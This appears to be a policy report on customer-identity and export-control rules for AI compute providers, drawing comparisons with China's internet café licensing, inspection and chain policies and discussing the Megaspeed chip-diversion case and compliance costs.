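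Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also argues that reporting customers without suspicion violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. This is less certain than the argument from the Act. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the amendment does not protect the records a bank keeps about its customers, although in 2018 the Court did protect records of where people's phones had been. The group's better argument is that the exemption for providers with good anti-abuse programmes would give them a reason to hand over more than the law required, because Commerce would consider whether they cooperated with investigators.

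### Would a size threshold protect ordinary users?

One reply to the privacy objection is to check only very large customers. Egan and Heim's scheme would start at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $30 million, far more than anyone spends hosting a blog or a private photo collection. This is a good reply if the aim is to find large training runs, and a provider can apply the threshold using its billing records without asking small customers who they are.

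A threshold is a poor answer to the privacy objection if the aim is to catch hackers. The 2021 presidential order was about foreigners who used American servers for cyberattacks. A server for a fraudulent website may cost only a few dollars a month, so a threshold that exempts dissidents would also exempt hackers. The Department of Commerce (2024) refused to exempt even small providers, arguing that attackers could use them to reach the whole network. Supporters of a threshold should acknowledge that it gives up catching hackers, one of the proposal's two aims, though that may be the right choice given the advisers' doubts about identity checks.

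Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommend a compute threshold for reports on AI models but would still require identity checks for foreign customers of any size. They warn that a threshold would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities and developers who split their work among several providers. It would also miss criminals who run a model someone else trained. They cite cybercriminals who used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

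Each of these gaps is a reason to lower the threshold later. Feldgoise and Dohmen expect the government to keep revising it, and Egan and Heim list better algorithms as a reason for lowering it. South Korea's identity rule first applied to websites with at least 300,000 visitors a day. South Korea cut this to 100,000 in 2009, and the number of sites covered rose from fewer than 40 to about 150.

A fixed threshold can also cover more people as computing gets cheaper, even if no official changes it. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million today. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $4.4 million after ten years and $137,000 after twenty, which many ordinary businesses could afford.

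American law would do little to stop an agency from lowering the threshold. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce could have set the technical conditions for reportable models by publishing a notice. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that doing this without public comment was unlawful. The November 2026 rule falls under export-control law, which Congress has largely exempted from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review. BIS is taking comments on its threshold anyway, but a company that dislikes the result would have trouble challenging it in court.

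Congress could set the threshold by statute, letting the agency raise it freely but requiring another vote to lower it. This might work better than requiring a vote for every change, because Congress moves slowly and the threshold may need to rise as computing gets cheaper. The statute could also cap the number of customers under scrutiny at, say, 500. If cheaper computing pushed the number above the cap, the agency would have to raise the threshold or explain to Congress why it needed to watch more customers.

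The November rule does not exempt small companies in the same way, so a data centre must ask about their parent companies too. But it only needs to know where the ultimate parent is headquartered, which is much less intrusive than collecting passports. The rule also gives a data centre no reason to question someone who rents a chip for a personal project.

### Rules for access to compute records

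The law should start by stating what officials may use the records for. The 2024 proposal listed three purposes: helping law enforcement obtain records, preventing malicious cyber activity, and safeguarding "the national security of the United States". Almost any request could fit the last one. BIS gives a much narrower purpose for the November rule, which is to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions. A law could let officials use the records only for that purpose, and not for tax cases or investigations of political speech, for example.

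Some records are also much more sensitive than others, so officials should need stronger legal grounds to see them. One possible arrangement for American providers is:

| Record | What an official would need |
| --- | --- |
| Total computing power supplied to listed companies, without names | Nothing, since the provider would report it regularly |
| A company's name, ultimate parent and chip-hours | A subpoena naming the company and the suspected violation |
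| Individual owners' details and log-in addresses | A court order |
| Detailed chip readings, code, data and models | A warrant |

BIS could use the regular totals to decide which data centres to look at, without receiving a list of customers like the one in India's monthly reports. The provider should also tell a customer about a request for their records once this would no longer harm the investigation. A café customer in China might never have learned of such a request.

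An American subpoena has little force in Malaysia, so BIS would have to get records there through the conditions of a chip licence. Similarly, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already requires some licence applicants to hand over lists of remote users before anyone suspects those users of anything. Since no judge is involved, the licensing rules would have to set any limits on what officials do with such a list.

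A provider's own government can demand its records too. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that providers forced to collect customer data are likely to receive government orders for it, and that civil society groups around the world could suffer. Under the 2024 proposal, a reseller in an authoritarian country would have held a list of local people who rented American servers. Local police could have asked for that list, and the surest way to protect the people on it is for the reseller not to have it.

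Providers therefore need a deadline for deleting records as well as a minimum period for keeping them. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy copies of Americans' identity documents as soon as they had checked them. Providers could do the same for foreigners, keeping only a note of which document they saw, when, and whether they accepted it. They could safely keep chip-hour totals for longer, because these are of little use to an identity thief.

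Customers' usage records would be useful to a competitor. A sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours shows that it has started training a large model, and roughly how large. Café owners had little use for information about what their customers were doing, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon both rent out chips and develop AI models. Their model-building teams should have no access to the records. Governments may also be tempted to use the records to help their own companies. Feldgoise and Dohmen expect allied countries to worry about the US government receiving information on their developers' models, and advise waiting to require such reports until allies have agreed to similar rules.

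A hacker who broke into a single national database of these records could learn where the most valuable models were being trained. The agency could reduce the damage by storing chip-hours under code numbers and leaving the names with the providers. Investigators would then need both sets of records to identify a customer, which would slow them down by perhaps a day.

Customers also need a way to challenge a refusal. In the earlier example of a provider with a million customers, 9,999 of the 10,098 that its system flagged were innocent. The 2024 proposal would have made providers report how often they refused accounts, but largely let them decide what to do for customers they had wrongly turned away. Commerce itself could have barred a foreign customer from American clouds or restricted a whole country, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. Before acting against a single customer,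 it would have had to consider how far the services served legitimate business. Before restricting a country, it would have had to consider factors such as how much malicious activity came from there and whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States.

A customer whom one provider turns away by mistake can try another, just as a teenager in Jinan could try the café down the street. But the customer may have nowhere else to go if providers share a list of suspect customers or the government orders all of them to refuse. In those cases, the customer should get written reasons that omit any secret evidence, and a review decided within a few weeks by someone who had no part in the refusal. The customer should also be able to challenge a government order in court. Under Decree 363, people who were refused permission to open a café were entitled to written reasons, but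 café customers had no similar right.

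## Inspecting venues and closing unlicensed ones

Internet cafés could serve customers faster and turn fewer away by skipping the identity check. The Chinese rules therefore depended on inspectors catching the cafés that did this, and on penalties that exceeded the profits from cheating. BIS has the same enforcement task, but it often cannot enter the data centres it would need to inspect.

### What a café could lose

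In China Daily's English version of Decree 363, a licensed café that failed to check identity cards, kept no log or altered its log faced a warning and possibly a fine of up to 15,000 yuan (about $1,800 in 2002). In serious cases the authorities could suspend its business, and the culture department could revoke its permit. The head of a café that lost its permit could not run another for five years.

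The police could impose the same penalties for fire hazards. Article 32 lists fixed bars on doors or windows and exits locked during business hours, both of which Lanjisu had.

Most cafés earned 100,000 yuan a year or less in 2012. For a café earning 100,000 yuan, the maximum fine was about eight weeks' income, which was bearable. Losing the permit was much worse because new permits were scarce.

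An unlicensed café had no permit to revoke, but under Article 27 the industry and commerce department could seal its premises and confiscate its takings and computers. If the café had taken in 10,000 yuan or more, its owner also faced a fine of five to ten times that turnover. The five-computer family café described earlier took in about 100 yuan a day, so it would reach 10,000 yuan in a little over three months. The minimum fine would then be 50,000 yuan, more than three times what the café had cost to set up. The five-year bar also applied to owners of unlicensed cafés.

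An inspector could check a licensed café in one visit by looking for the permit on the wall, counting the computers, comparing the log with the people in the seats and trying the fire exit. Inspectors also came often. DFC Intelligence (2013), a market research firm, reports 136,000 licensed cafés in 2012, when inspectors made about 2.4 million visits. That is nearly 18 visits per café, or about one every three weeks. Some of those visits were presumably very short, and some were to unlicensed cafés.

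### Counting the closures

CECC's *Xinhua Reports Chinese Authorities Sanctioned or Closed Over 70,000 Internet Cafes* (2005) cites culture ministry officials, who said that in a government campaign between February and December 2004, the authorities sanctioned 21,000 cafés, revoked the licences of 2,131 and shut down 47,000 others. The three figures add up to about 70,000, but the 21,000 sanctioned cafés probably got fines or suspensions and later reopened.

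InternetNews' *Chinese Internet Crackdown*, which appears to describe the same campaign, reports that officials shut down only 1,600 cafés between February and August. It adds that they suspended 18,000 others and imposed more than $12 million in fines.

The longer period explains some of the gap, but differences in what was counted probably explain most of it. The 1,600 closures are close to the 2,131 revoked licences, and the 18,000 suspensions are close to the 21,000 sanctions. The August count has no figure close to the 47,000. Those were probably unlicensed cafés, which the industry and commerce departments closed, so the culture ministry may not have had the figures by August. If this guess is correct, both counts are right.

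InternetNews also writes that officials inspected 1.8 million cafés. China never had nearly that many, so the number must refer to visits.

The most quoted figure, from a culture ministry report, is more than 130,000 closures over six years, nearly 7,000 of them in 2010 (China Daily, *China shuts down 130,000 unlicensed Internet cafes*, 2011). All of these cafés were unlicensed, while DFC Intelligence's total of 144,000 cafés in 2010, which comes from the games company Tencent, leaves unlicensed cafés out. The two figures therefore don't show that the government closed almost half of the trade. The licensed trade grew by 27 percent between 2003 and 2010 while the closures went on.

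DFC Intelligence (2015) reports a culture ministry estimate that 14,000 of 156,000 cafés were operating illegally in 2014. The 14,000 might include licensed cafés that broke the rules.

| Period | Cafés | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | 113,000 | Licensed cafés in business |
| February to August 2004 | 1,600 | Shut down, probably licensed ones only |
| February to December 2004 | 47,000 | Shut down, probably unlicensed |
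| February to December 2004 | 2,131 | Licences revoked |
| Six years to 2010 | 130,000 | Unlicensed cafés closed |
| 2010 | 144,000 | Licensed cafés in business |
| 2014 | 2,000 | Licences revoked |
| 2014 | 14,000 of 156,000 | Operating illegally |

### Why unlicensed cafés kept coming back

Closing cafés does not seem to have deterred other owners. The government closed an average of about 22,000 a year for six years, which suggests that new unlicensed cafés kept opening or that old ones reopened. The 130,000 closures may include some cafés that were closed two or three times.

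The economics help explain this. If there were still 150,000 unlicensed cafés at the start of 2004, as Time had estimated for 2002, closing 47,000 of them gave each café roughly a one-in-three chance of closure that year. A small café could recover its costs in half a year, so most owners would get their money back before an inspector arrived. The fine in Article 27 was large enough to change an owner's decision to open, but only if officials collected it.

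The authorities may not have collected much. China Daily reports that they confiscated 391,000 yuan from illegal cafés in 2010. That is about 56 yuan for each of the nearly 7,000 closures, or half a day's takings for the five-computer café. The low figure suggests that officials rarely worked out what an unlicensed café had earned, which they needed to know to set the fine. It probably leaves out fines and seized computers, so it doesn't prove that owners were punished lightly.

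Campaigns are also temporary, so an owner with five computers could put them in a back room for two months and then bring them out again. The 2015 campaign was due to run until January. It was aimed mainly at rural areas, which the ministry had already promised in 2011 to focus on.

Unlicensed cafés fell from roughly three-quarters of the trade in 2002 to perhaps a tenth in 2014, a big drop even allowing for different definitions. Inspections explain part of it, but the number of licensed cafés also rose, from 46,000 in 2002, according to Time, to 113,000 in 2003, according to Tencent. If the two counts are comparable, a great many unlicensed cafés must have obtained permits in about a year, so inspectors didn't have to close them. Later, home computers and smartphones reduced demand for cafés of any kind. The 2007 freeze on new permits seems to have encouraged unlicensed cafés, since Pew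 reported unofficial ones appearing in private houses.

Bribery or local protection could explain why officials did not close a café that every teenager in town could find. The State Council evidently worried about both. Under Decree 363, officials can be prosecuted if they take bribes to approve an unqualified café or overlook violations. Article 36 requires different officials to impose and collect fines, and sends the money to the State Treasury, so that a local office could not fund itself by fining the cafés it inspected.

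These rules show that the government feared café bribery, but not how common it was, and no national figures seem to exist. A shortage of rural inspectors would explain the same facts, as would local officials who took no bribes but saw little harm in the only place in town with computers.

### What BIS can do to a data centre abroad

BIS can't seal a data centre in Malaysia the way Chinese officials could seal an internet café, so it has to work through suppliers subject to American law.

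The simplest power is to refuse a licence. Refusal stops a lawful supplier from sending more chips, but only if someone applies or knows that they should apply.

BIS can also put the company on the Entity List. The terms vary, but in the strictest cases suppliers need a licence to sell the company anything covered by US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS presumes it will refuse. Banks and business partners may also take the listing as a warning, and some will stop dealing with the company even where the law allows them to continue.

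Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can bar them from dealing in American exports. The Justice Department handles criminal cases. The fines can deter sellers even if detection is rare, because a seller who makes a 20 percent profit on an illegal shipment only breaks even at a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum fine. But a Malaysian company with no American assets can ignore the fine, leaving BIS mainly with the threat of cutting off its future supply.

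American export rules also forbid anyone to service, finance or use an item they know was exported illegally, so a repair firm could break the law by fixing a server it knows was smuggled. BIS's May 2026 guidance to data-centre operators weakened this threat.

Finally, BIS can act against a whole country, as it did in November when it imposed a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. This measure is blunt because, like the Beijing mayor's closure of every café in the city after the fire, it also affects operators who have done nothing wrong. Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS has not established how much of the diversion problem new licences would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing controls.

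All of these powers work more slowly than cutting off a café's internet. In 2001 China forbade internet providers to connect unlicensed cafés, and a café that lost its connection had to stop trading immediately. A data centre that loses its chip supplier can keep running the chips it has, though it will lose more business over time as customers leave for newer and faster ones. A customer who needs only six more months to finish a training run may not mind using the older chips.

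### Staff and budget

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the year, with 25 officials stationed abroad. Its staff cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some of them work on AI chips.

Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The administration's 2027 request for it was more modest, at $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Congress may not approve that. For 2026, the bureau requested $303 million for the whole agency, including money to more than double its officers abroad (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), but Congress approved $235 million, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Torres puts the 2027 request for the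 whole agency at $450 million.

It is hard to tell whether 669 is the right number. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. It had last planned staffing across the whole agency in 2016.

Kessler could point to much larger fines. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and had already doubled the 2025 amount by July 2026. He mentioned three settlements: $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and $36 million in a case involving Bosch. None of the three companies rents out computing power, and all have large businesses in the United States that they want to protect. His example closest to the data-centre problem was an indictment of three people accused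 of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia.

Honest companies have been getting less help. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have grown. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes a department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Applied Materials can pay lawyers to interpret a new rule, but a data-centre operator in Johor with 40 employees, asked for the first time to trace its customers' ultimate parent companies, may make an honest mistake. BIS would then use scarce investigators to pursue it.

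### The Megaspeed affair

The best-known test of these powers is Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of helping Chinese customers get American chips. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, its former chief executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts Nvidia's sales to China through these ties at more than $7 billion. The figures may not conflict, since the first covers all the deals and the second only sales to China.

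*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) summarises the official account. The Commerce and Justice departments noticed "suspicious activity" in 2024. In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. That May, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. US officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, who left the company at the end of August.

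Commerce's investigation then seems to have stalled. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after a lawyer for Nvidia called Kessler, investigators had to clear any contact with the company through him. Commerce has not said who gave the order. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) relays a similar account from the New York Times. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked Commerce for the case and took the lead in a criminal investigation.

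In early 2026 Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help in tracing Nvidia chips. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that the police found empty racks and no AI chips. This suggests that nobody had installed the hardware there, but the raid could not show where the chips were.

Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026. By then the case had become a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down that month after press reports that included his personal ties to Alice Huang. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that Commerce added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November.

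The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all on the strictest terms. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. This low standard of proof did not require BIS to wait for a conviction, which makes the 17 months between Nvidia's "no sell" decision and the listing harder to explain. Other suppliers had no public warning during those months.

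Some of the delay may have innocent explanations. A public listing can alert suspects during a criminal investigation, and an agency may sensibly want one senior person to deal with a large company's lawyers. But Megaspeed does not seem to be an isolated case. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. One former official told CBS that "Cases died inside Commerce." Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

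These accounts come largely from insiders, and no court has tested them. If they are right, more money for BIS would not have saved those cases, and the penalty totals are a poor measure of chip enforcement, since fines rose twentyfold in the same year that the chip investigations reportedly stalled. Article 36 of the café decree was meant to keep a local office's finances from influencing its penalty decisions. BIS may need a similar barrier between its investigators and officials who also want American companies to sell more chips. For example, a rule could require any order to stop or restrict an investigation to be in writing and go to the department's inspector general.

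### Inspecting a data hall

BIS would have far fewer sites to inspect than China's café inspectors did. If 1,000 data centres outside the United States and China have enough advanced chips to matter, visiting each twice a year would take 2,000 visits, compared with 2.4 million café visits in 2012. Each of BIS's 25 officials abroad would have to make 80 visits a year, which is too many on top of their other work. If Congress pays for 65 officials, each would make only about 31.

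Large data centres are also hard to hide, and inspectors do not have to check every chip. The Malaysian hall in the earlier example has 2,000 chips in 250 servers. If the owner has secretly sold 25 of the servers, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would need to compare serial numbers with the original seller's records, because the owner could otherwise fill the gaps with borrowed machines.

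Inspecting chips on site works well against smuggling but does very little against remote access, which is what the November 2026 rule is about. An inspector who finds all 2,000 chips in place and running still doesn't know who is using them. A café inspector could look at the customers, but a data center inspector has only a list of account names. Checking that list means going through contracts, bills and ownership records, which an accountant might do better than an engineer.

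BIS also needs permission to visit. Foreign governments sometimes cooperate, as Singapore and Indonesia did over Megaspeed. But a request takes time, and the more people know about a visit, the more likely someone is to warn the owner. Under a 2022 policy, if a government keeps blocking a check, BIS can add the company to a list of unverified buyers and later to the Entity List. Each stage takes 60 days, and the owner could move many servers in that time.

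Hidden ownership makes it easy to evade a listing even after a successful case. BIS listed seven companies by name, but the people behind a listed company can register another in a few days, and a supplier who compares only names will find no match. Names can be confusing even without deceit. The listing places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is an Indonesian form of company and police raided a firm with almost the same name in Indonesia.

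The café rules dealt with this through the five-year bar, which applied to the person even if the next café had a different name. The bar probably worked better on licensed cafés, which had to register the person in charge, than on unlicensed ones, where a relative could run the business instead. BIS can also put individuals on the Entity List, but all seven entries in the Megaspeed listing are companies. Naming the people who run a diversion scheme would make it harder for them to start again, but BIS should have stronger evidence for naming a person than a risk that a company might become involved in diversion.

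## Deciding what happens to small venues

China had well over 100,000 internet cafés to inspect, most of them independent businesses. From 2003 the culture ministry tried to bring them under a few large companies, which it expected to be easier to supervise. It dropped most of this policy about ten years later. Regulators of compute providers also have to decide what happens to small companies, because a duty that Amazon could easily meet could put a company with a hundred chips out of business.

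### Ten chains for 110,000 cafés

In April 2003 the ministry defined a chain as several cafés "under the unified administration of the head office", according to China Law & Practice's *Ministry of Culture, Strengthening the Administration of Chain Operation of Internet Access* (2003). Two months later it licensed ten companies to build national chains. China Daily's *Groups gain licences for Internet chains* (2003) reports that most were state-owned companies or their subsidiaries, such as the telecoms operator China Unicom. Each of the ten had to open at least 20 cafés in at least two provinces and hold a controlling stake in any franchise. Each province could approve three more chains of its own. Culture departments would refuse applications from individuals.

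That October a ministry official announced that large chains would manage most of the country's 110,000 cafés within three years. China Daily's *Internet cafes to be managed in chains* (2003) adds that there would be fewer than 100 chain operators, so each would have had to manage more than 550 cafés on average.

Some people outside the government also thought chains would be easier to control, though they did not welcome this. A café owner in Anhui province named Chen said in Radio Free Asia's *China To Shake Up Cybercafes* that officials had no time to install monitoring software in every small café, and that owners could delete it afterwards. Li Hongkuan, an exiled magazine editor, pointed out that trouble at one café in a chain would implicate all the others. A company with 500 cafés therefore has a much stronger reason to control its clerks than a family that owns one.

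### Minimum sizes and the freeze of 2007

The government also limited the number of cafés. In 2004 officials said that "in principle" there would be no new ones, according to CECC's *Chinese Authorities Consider Loosening Some Restrictions on Internet Cafes* (2004). The Ministry of Culture's *Notice Concerning Further Deepening Internet Cafe Management Work* (2005), which eight other bodies signed, required provinces to plan how many cafés they would allow and where. Provinces also had to set minimums for floor area, number of computers and space per computer.

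By 2014 a new café needed at least 100 computers and 100 square metres, according to Niko Partners' *New i-Cafe and Internet Policies in China* (2014). The trade association, 全国网吧行业协会, found that about 52 percent of cafés had fewer than 100 computers in 2012. Presumably these cafés had opened before the minimum applied, or in provinces with a lower one. The rule therefore protected small cafés that already had permits against new small competitors.

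In March 2007 fourteen government departments banned new cafés for the rest of the year, as CTV News' *China won't allow new Internet cafes* (2007) reports. The Mail & Guardian's *Worried China bans new internet cafés for a year* (2007) gives internet addiction and juvenile crime as the reasons. Owners who already had planning approval had until 30 June to finish their cafés. Chains could still grow by buying existing cafés, a practice the 2005 notice had encouraged.

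### What a permit was worth

Within months of the freeze, a café permit in Shanghai cost more than a million yuan ($132,000) on the black market. *Net cafe licenses getting costly* (Cao, 2007) describes an advertisement for a 100-computer café at 1.5 million yuan, about 1.2 million of it for the permit. That would have paid for more than 70 of the five-computer family cafés described earlier. Officials told Cao that the trade was illegal but hard to trace.

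Permits were also sold outside Shanghai. A culture ministry official said people in some areas were still selling them at high profits, according to a Xinhua report in China Digital Times' *China Cracks Down on Sales of Internet Bar Licenses*. GigaLaw's *China to Stop Licensing New Internet Cafes* (2007) reports that regulators began inspecting the whole trade that June, looking for cafés that rented out their permits. Under Article 29 of Decree 363, an owner who rented out a permit could lose it and pay up to five times the illegal turnover. No national count of sold or rented permits seems to exist.

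Scarcity probably made licensed owners more careful, because losing a permit worth 1.2 million yuan would hurt them far more than a 15,000-yuan fine. But it also rewarded renting out permits and opening cafés without one. The gains went to existing permit holders, with no benefit to customers.

Because permits were scarce, local officials could also charge for them. In January 2012 an office in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, told cafés to pay 300,000 yuan into an "integrity" fund when they applied to open or renewed their paperwork. *30万诚信守法基金折射网吧行业经营尴尬* (赵, 2012) reports that the office admitted no law required the payment and said it was carrying out work assigned by the city's leaders. The payment would have equaled three years' income for a café earning 100,000 yuan a year.

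If BIS limited the number of approved data centres, an approved one would be worth more than its chips and buildings. A company that could not pass the checks might buy a data centre that already had. BIS should therefore suspend a data centre's approval when its ultimate parent changes, until it has checked the new parent.

### Chains on paper

The chains grew much more slowly than the ministry had planned. In 2009 the ministry tried again, with a stricter definition of a chain and policies to help chains buy independent cafés. Marbridge Daily's *China Encourages Internet Cafe Consolidation* (2009) reports that a national chain now needed 50 million yuan in capital and at least 30 directly managed cafés across three provinces. A regional chain needed 10 million yuan and five cafés.

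The results were most dramatic in Liaoning, a north-eastern province. The US Consulate Shenyang's *Internet Freedom in China* (2010), a leaked diplomatic cable, cites press reports that the share of cafés belonging to a franchise rose from under 10 percent to over 99 percent in 2009. The province stopped giving permits to new independent cafés and made internet providers charge chains 30 percent less. Four state-owned companies came to control 80 percent of Liaoning's cafés.

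The number of cafés in the province fell only from 8,094 to 7,413, so nearly all the growth must have come from existing cafés signing up. One clerk told the consulate's staff that she knew nothing about the move to franchises, and that her café stayed open 24 hours a day despite the midnight closing rule. But cafés did check identity. The American diplomat could not use a computer because the scanner did not recognise his identity card, and a Chinese contact who had kept his café independent used the same monitoring software as the chains. Liaoning therefore seems to have been able to enforce identity checks in small cafés without merging them, though another American got into one café with a small bribe.

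Chains had about 30 percent of China's internet cafés in 2010 (Global Voices Advocacy, *China*, 2011) and 40 percent in 2012 (Marbridge Daily, *China's 2012 Internet Café Market Down 13% YoY*, 2013). Head offices controlled fewer cafés than these figures suggest. The national internet café industry association (全国网吧行业协会) counted only four recognised national chains in 2012, with 3,381 cafés, or 2.5 percent of the total. One of them, Ruide Online, owned 91 of its 330 cafés, and the rest were franchises.

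The association complained that many chains were "linked but not locked", a pun on the two characters of the Chinese word for a chain. Often only a paper contract tied a franchise café to its head office, and the head office gave the café little help and had little power over it. The law also did not make clear whether the head office was liable when the café broke the rules. The ministry had known about the problem since at least 2005, when it issued a notice telling officials to end "false chain phenomena". Li's argument about chains depends on one café's offence hurting the others, which might not happen in a chain with such weak ties.

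Jiangsu, Shandong and Sichuan dealt with this by reserving all their new permits for cafés that chains owned directly. Requiring direct ownership produces real chains, but slowly, because a company has to pay for every café itself.

The trade's revenue fell 12.96 percent in 2010, from 88.6 billion yuan to 77.12 billion. Global Voices Advocacy blames the pressure on small cafés, but that is doubtful because cafés gained users that year while average spending per user fell from roughly 657 yuan to 473. If the policy had mainly removed competitors, the surviving cafés should have been able to charge more. Revenue fell further, to 53.7 billion yuan in 2012, and the association mostly blames rising costs and the spread of smartphones.

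### The reversal of 2014

The ministry stopped requiring new cafés to belong to chains in 2013. In November 2014 it and three other departments removed the cap on the number of cafés and the 100-computer minimum. Zhou's *China eases restrictions on number of internet cafes but adds space requirements* reports that a café then needed only 20 square metres, with at least two square metres for each computer.

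A village café in Sichuan shows how much this changed. A Pew Research Center researcher who visited in 2007 found about ten old computers in a room of roughly 12 by 20 feet. That is about 22 square metres, or 2.2 for each computer, so the room would just have met the new size rules. Under the old minimum, a new café in that mountain village would have needed ten times as many computers, though four people were online when the researcher came in.

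Han Xianfeng, a culture ministry official, said the strict limits had led to the spread of illegal cafés. He said the larger cities had enough cafés, but demand was still strong on their outskirts, in small towns and in the countryside. Officials rarely blame their own ministry's rules for illegal businesses, and the unofficial cafés that appeared after the 2007 freeze support his claim. But unlicensed cafés had become a much smaller part of the trade while the limits were in force. The limits probably kept illegal cafés going mainly in places that had few legal ones.

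China had about 140,000 internet cafés in 2014, with revenue of 57 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China to rate Internet cafes for better service* (2015). Both figures are slightly higher than in 2012, but the new rules came too late in 2014 to explain the difference. The government could still reverse those rules, because the Chinese text of Decree 363 as amended in December 2024, 国务院's *互联网上网服务营业场所管理条例* (2002), lets culture departments set minimum sizes and limit the number of cafés.

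### Who rents out AI chips

The compute market already has large providers comparable to the internet café chains. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These shares include spending on websites and databases, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

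Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda sell to the large clouds. CoreWeave received 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, which rented capacity partly to serve its own customers. Resellers are the hardest group to count because a provider may not know which customers are reselling.

In rented AI compute, online marketplaces are the closest equivalent to a family-run internet café. On Vast.ai, anyone from a data-centre company to a person with a few gaming cards at home can rent out a machine to strangers. Akash, a similar network, lets customers pay in cryptocurrency.

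Identity checks vary with the size of the order and the kind of supplier. The table shows common practice, though some companies may ask for more.

| Supplier | Small online order | Large order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud | Name, address, telephone number and payment card | Request for more capacity, often a contract and credit check |
| Specialist AI cloud | Email address and payment card | Contract and credit check |
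| Reseller | Varies | Varies, and the chip owner may see only the reseller |
| Marketplace | Email address and payment card, or only a cryptocurrency wallet | Often the same as for a small order |

A payment card is a useful identity check because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. The check fails if the card is stolen, and it does not reveal a company's ultimate parent. For AI chips, limits on new accounts help more. Amazon typically gives new customers no access to its most powerful AI machines until they request it, so its staff can ask questions before those customers use any.

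Most owners on a marketplace fall far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it would take roughly 2,270 of them to exceed the threshold. A marketplace with 300 owners of eight cards each would have enough in total, but BIS adds up separate sites only if they are "linked data centers", and 300 homes probably don't qualify. Home internet connections would also make training a large model across those cards very slow.

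### The cost for a small provider

Suppose that a programme for checking customers costs $500,000 a year in staff, database subscriptions and legal advice, whatever the provider's size.

| Provider's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.005% |
| $100 million | 0.5% |
| $13 million | 3.8% |
| $2 million | 25% |

At $2 per chip-hour, a provider with $2 million in revenue rents out about 114 H100s around the clock. One with $13 million rents out about 757, the most a provider can have without exceeding the November threshold. A provider that has only H100s and no linked sites therefore can't exceed the threshold until its revenue is above $13 million, when the programme would cost it less than 4 percent of revenue.

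Newer chips make this worse for small companies. A single rack of 72 Rubin chips may exceed the threshold. At an assumed $6 per chip-hour, the rack would bring in about $3.8 million a year, and the programme would cost 13 percent of that.

A fixed cost of $500,000 exaggerates the difference, because a provider with 20 customers has much less checking to do than Amazon. Banks give a better idea of how compliance costs change with size. GAO studied 11 American banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 cost each of the three smallest about 2 percent of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1 percent. The small banks spent a larger share, but the gap was far smaller than the 5,000-fold gap between the top and bottom of the table.

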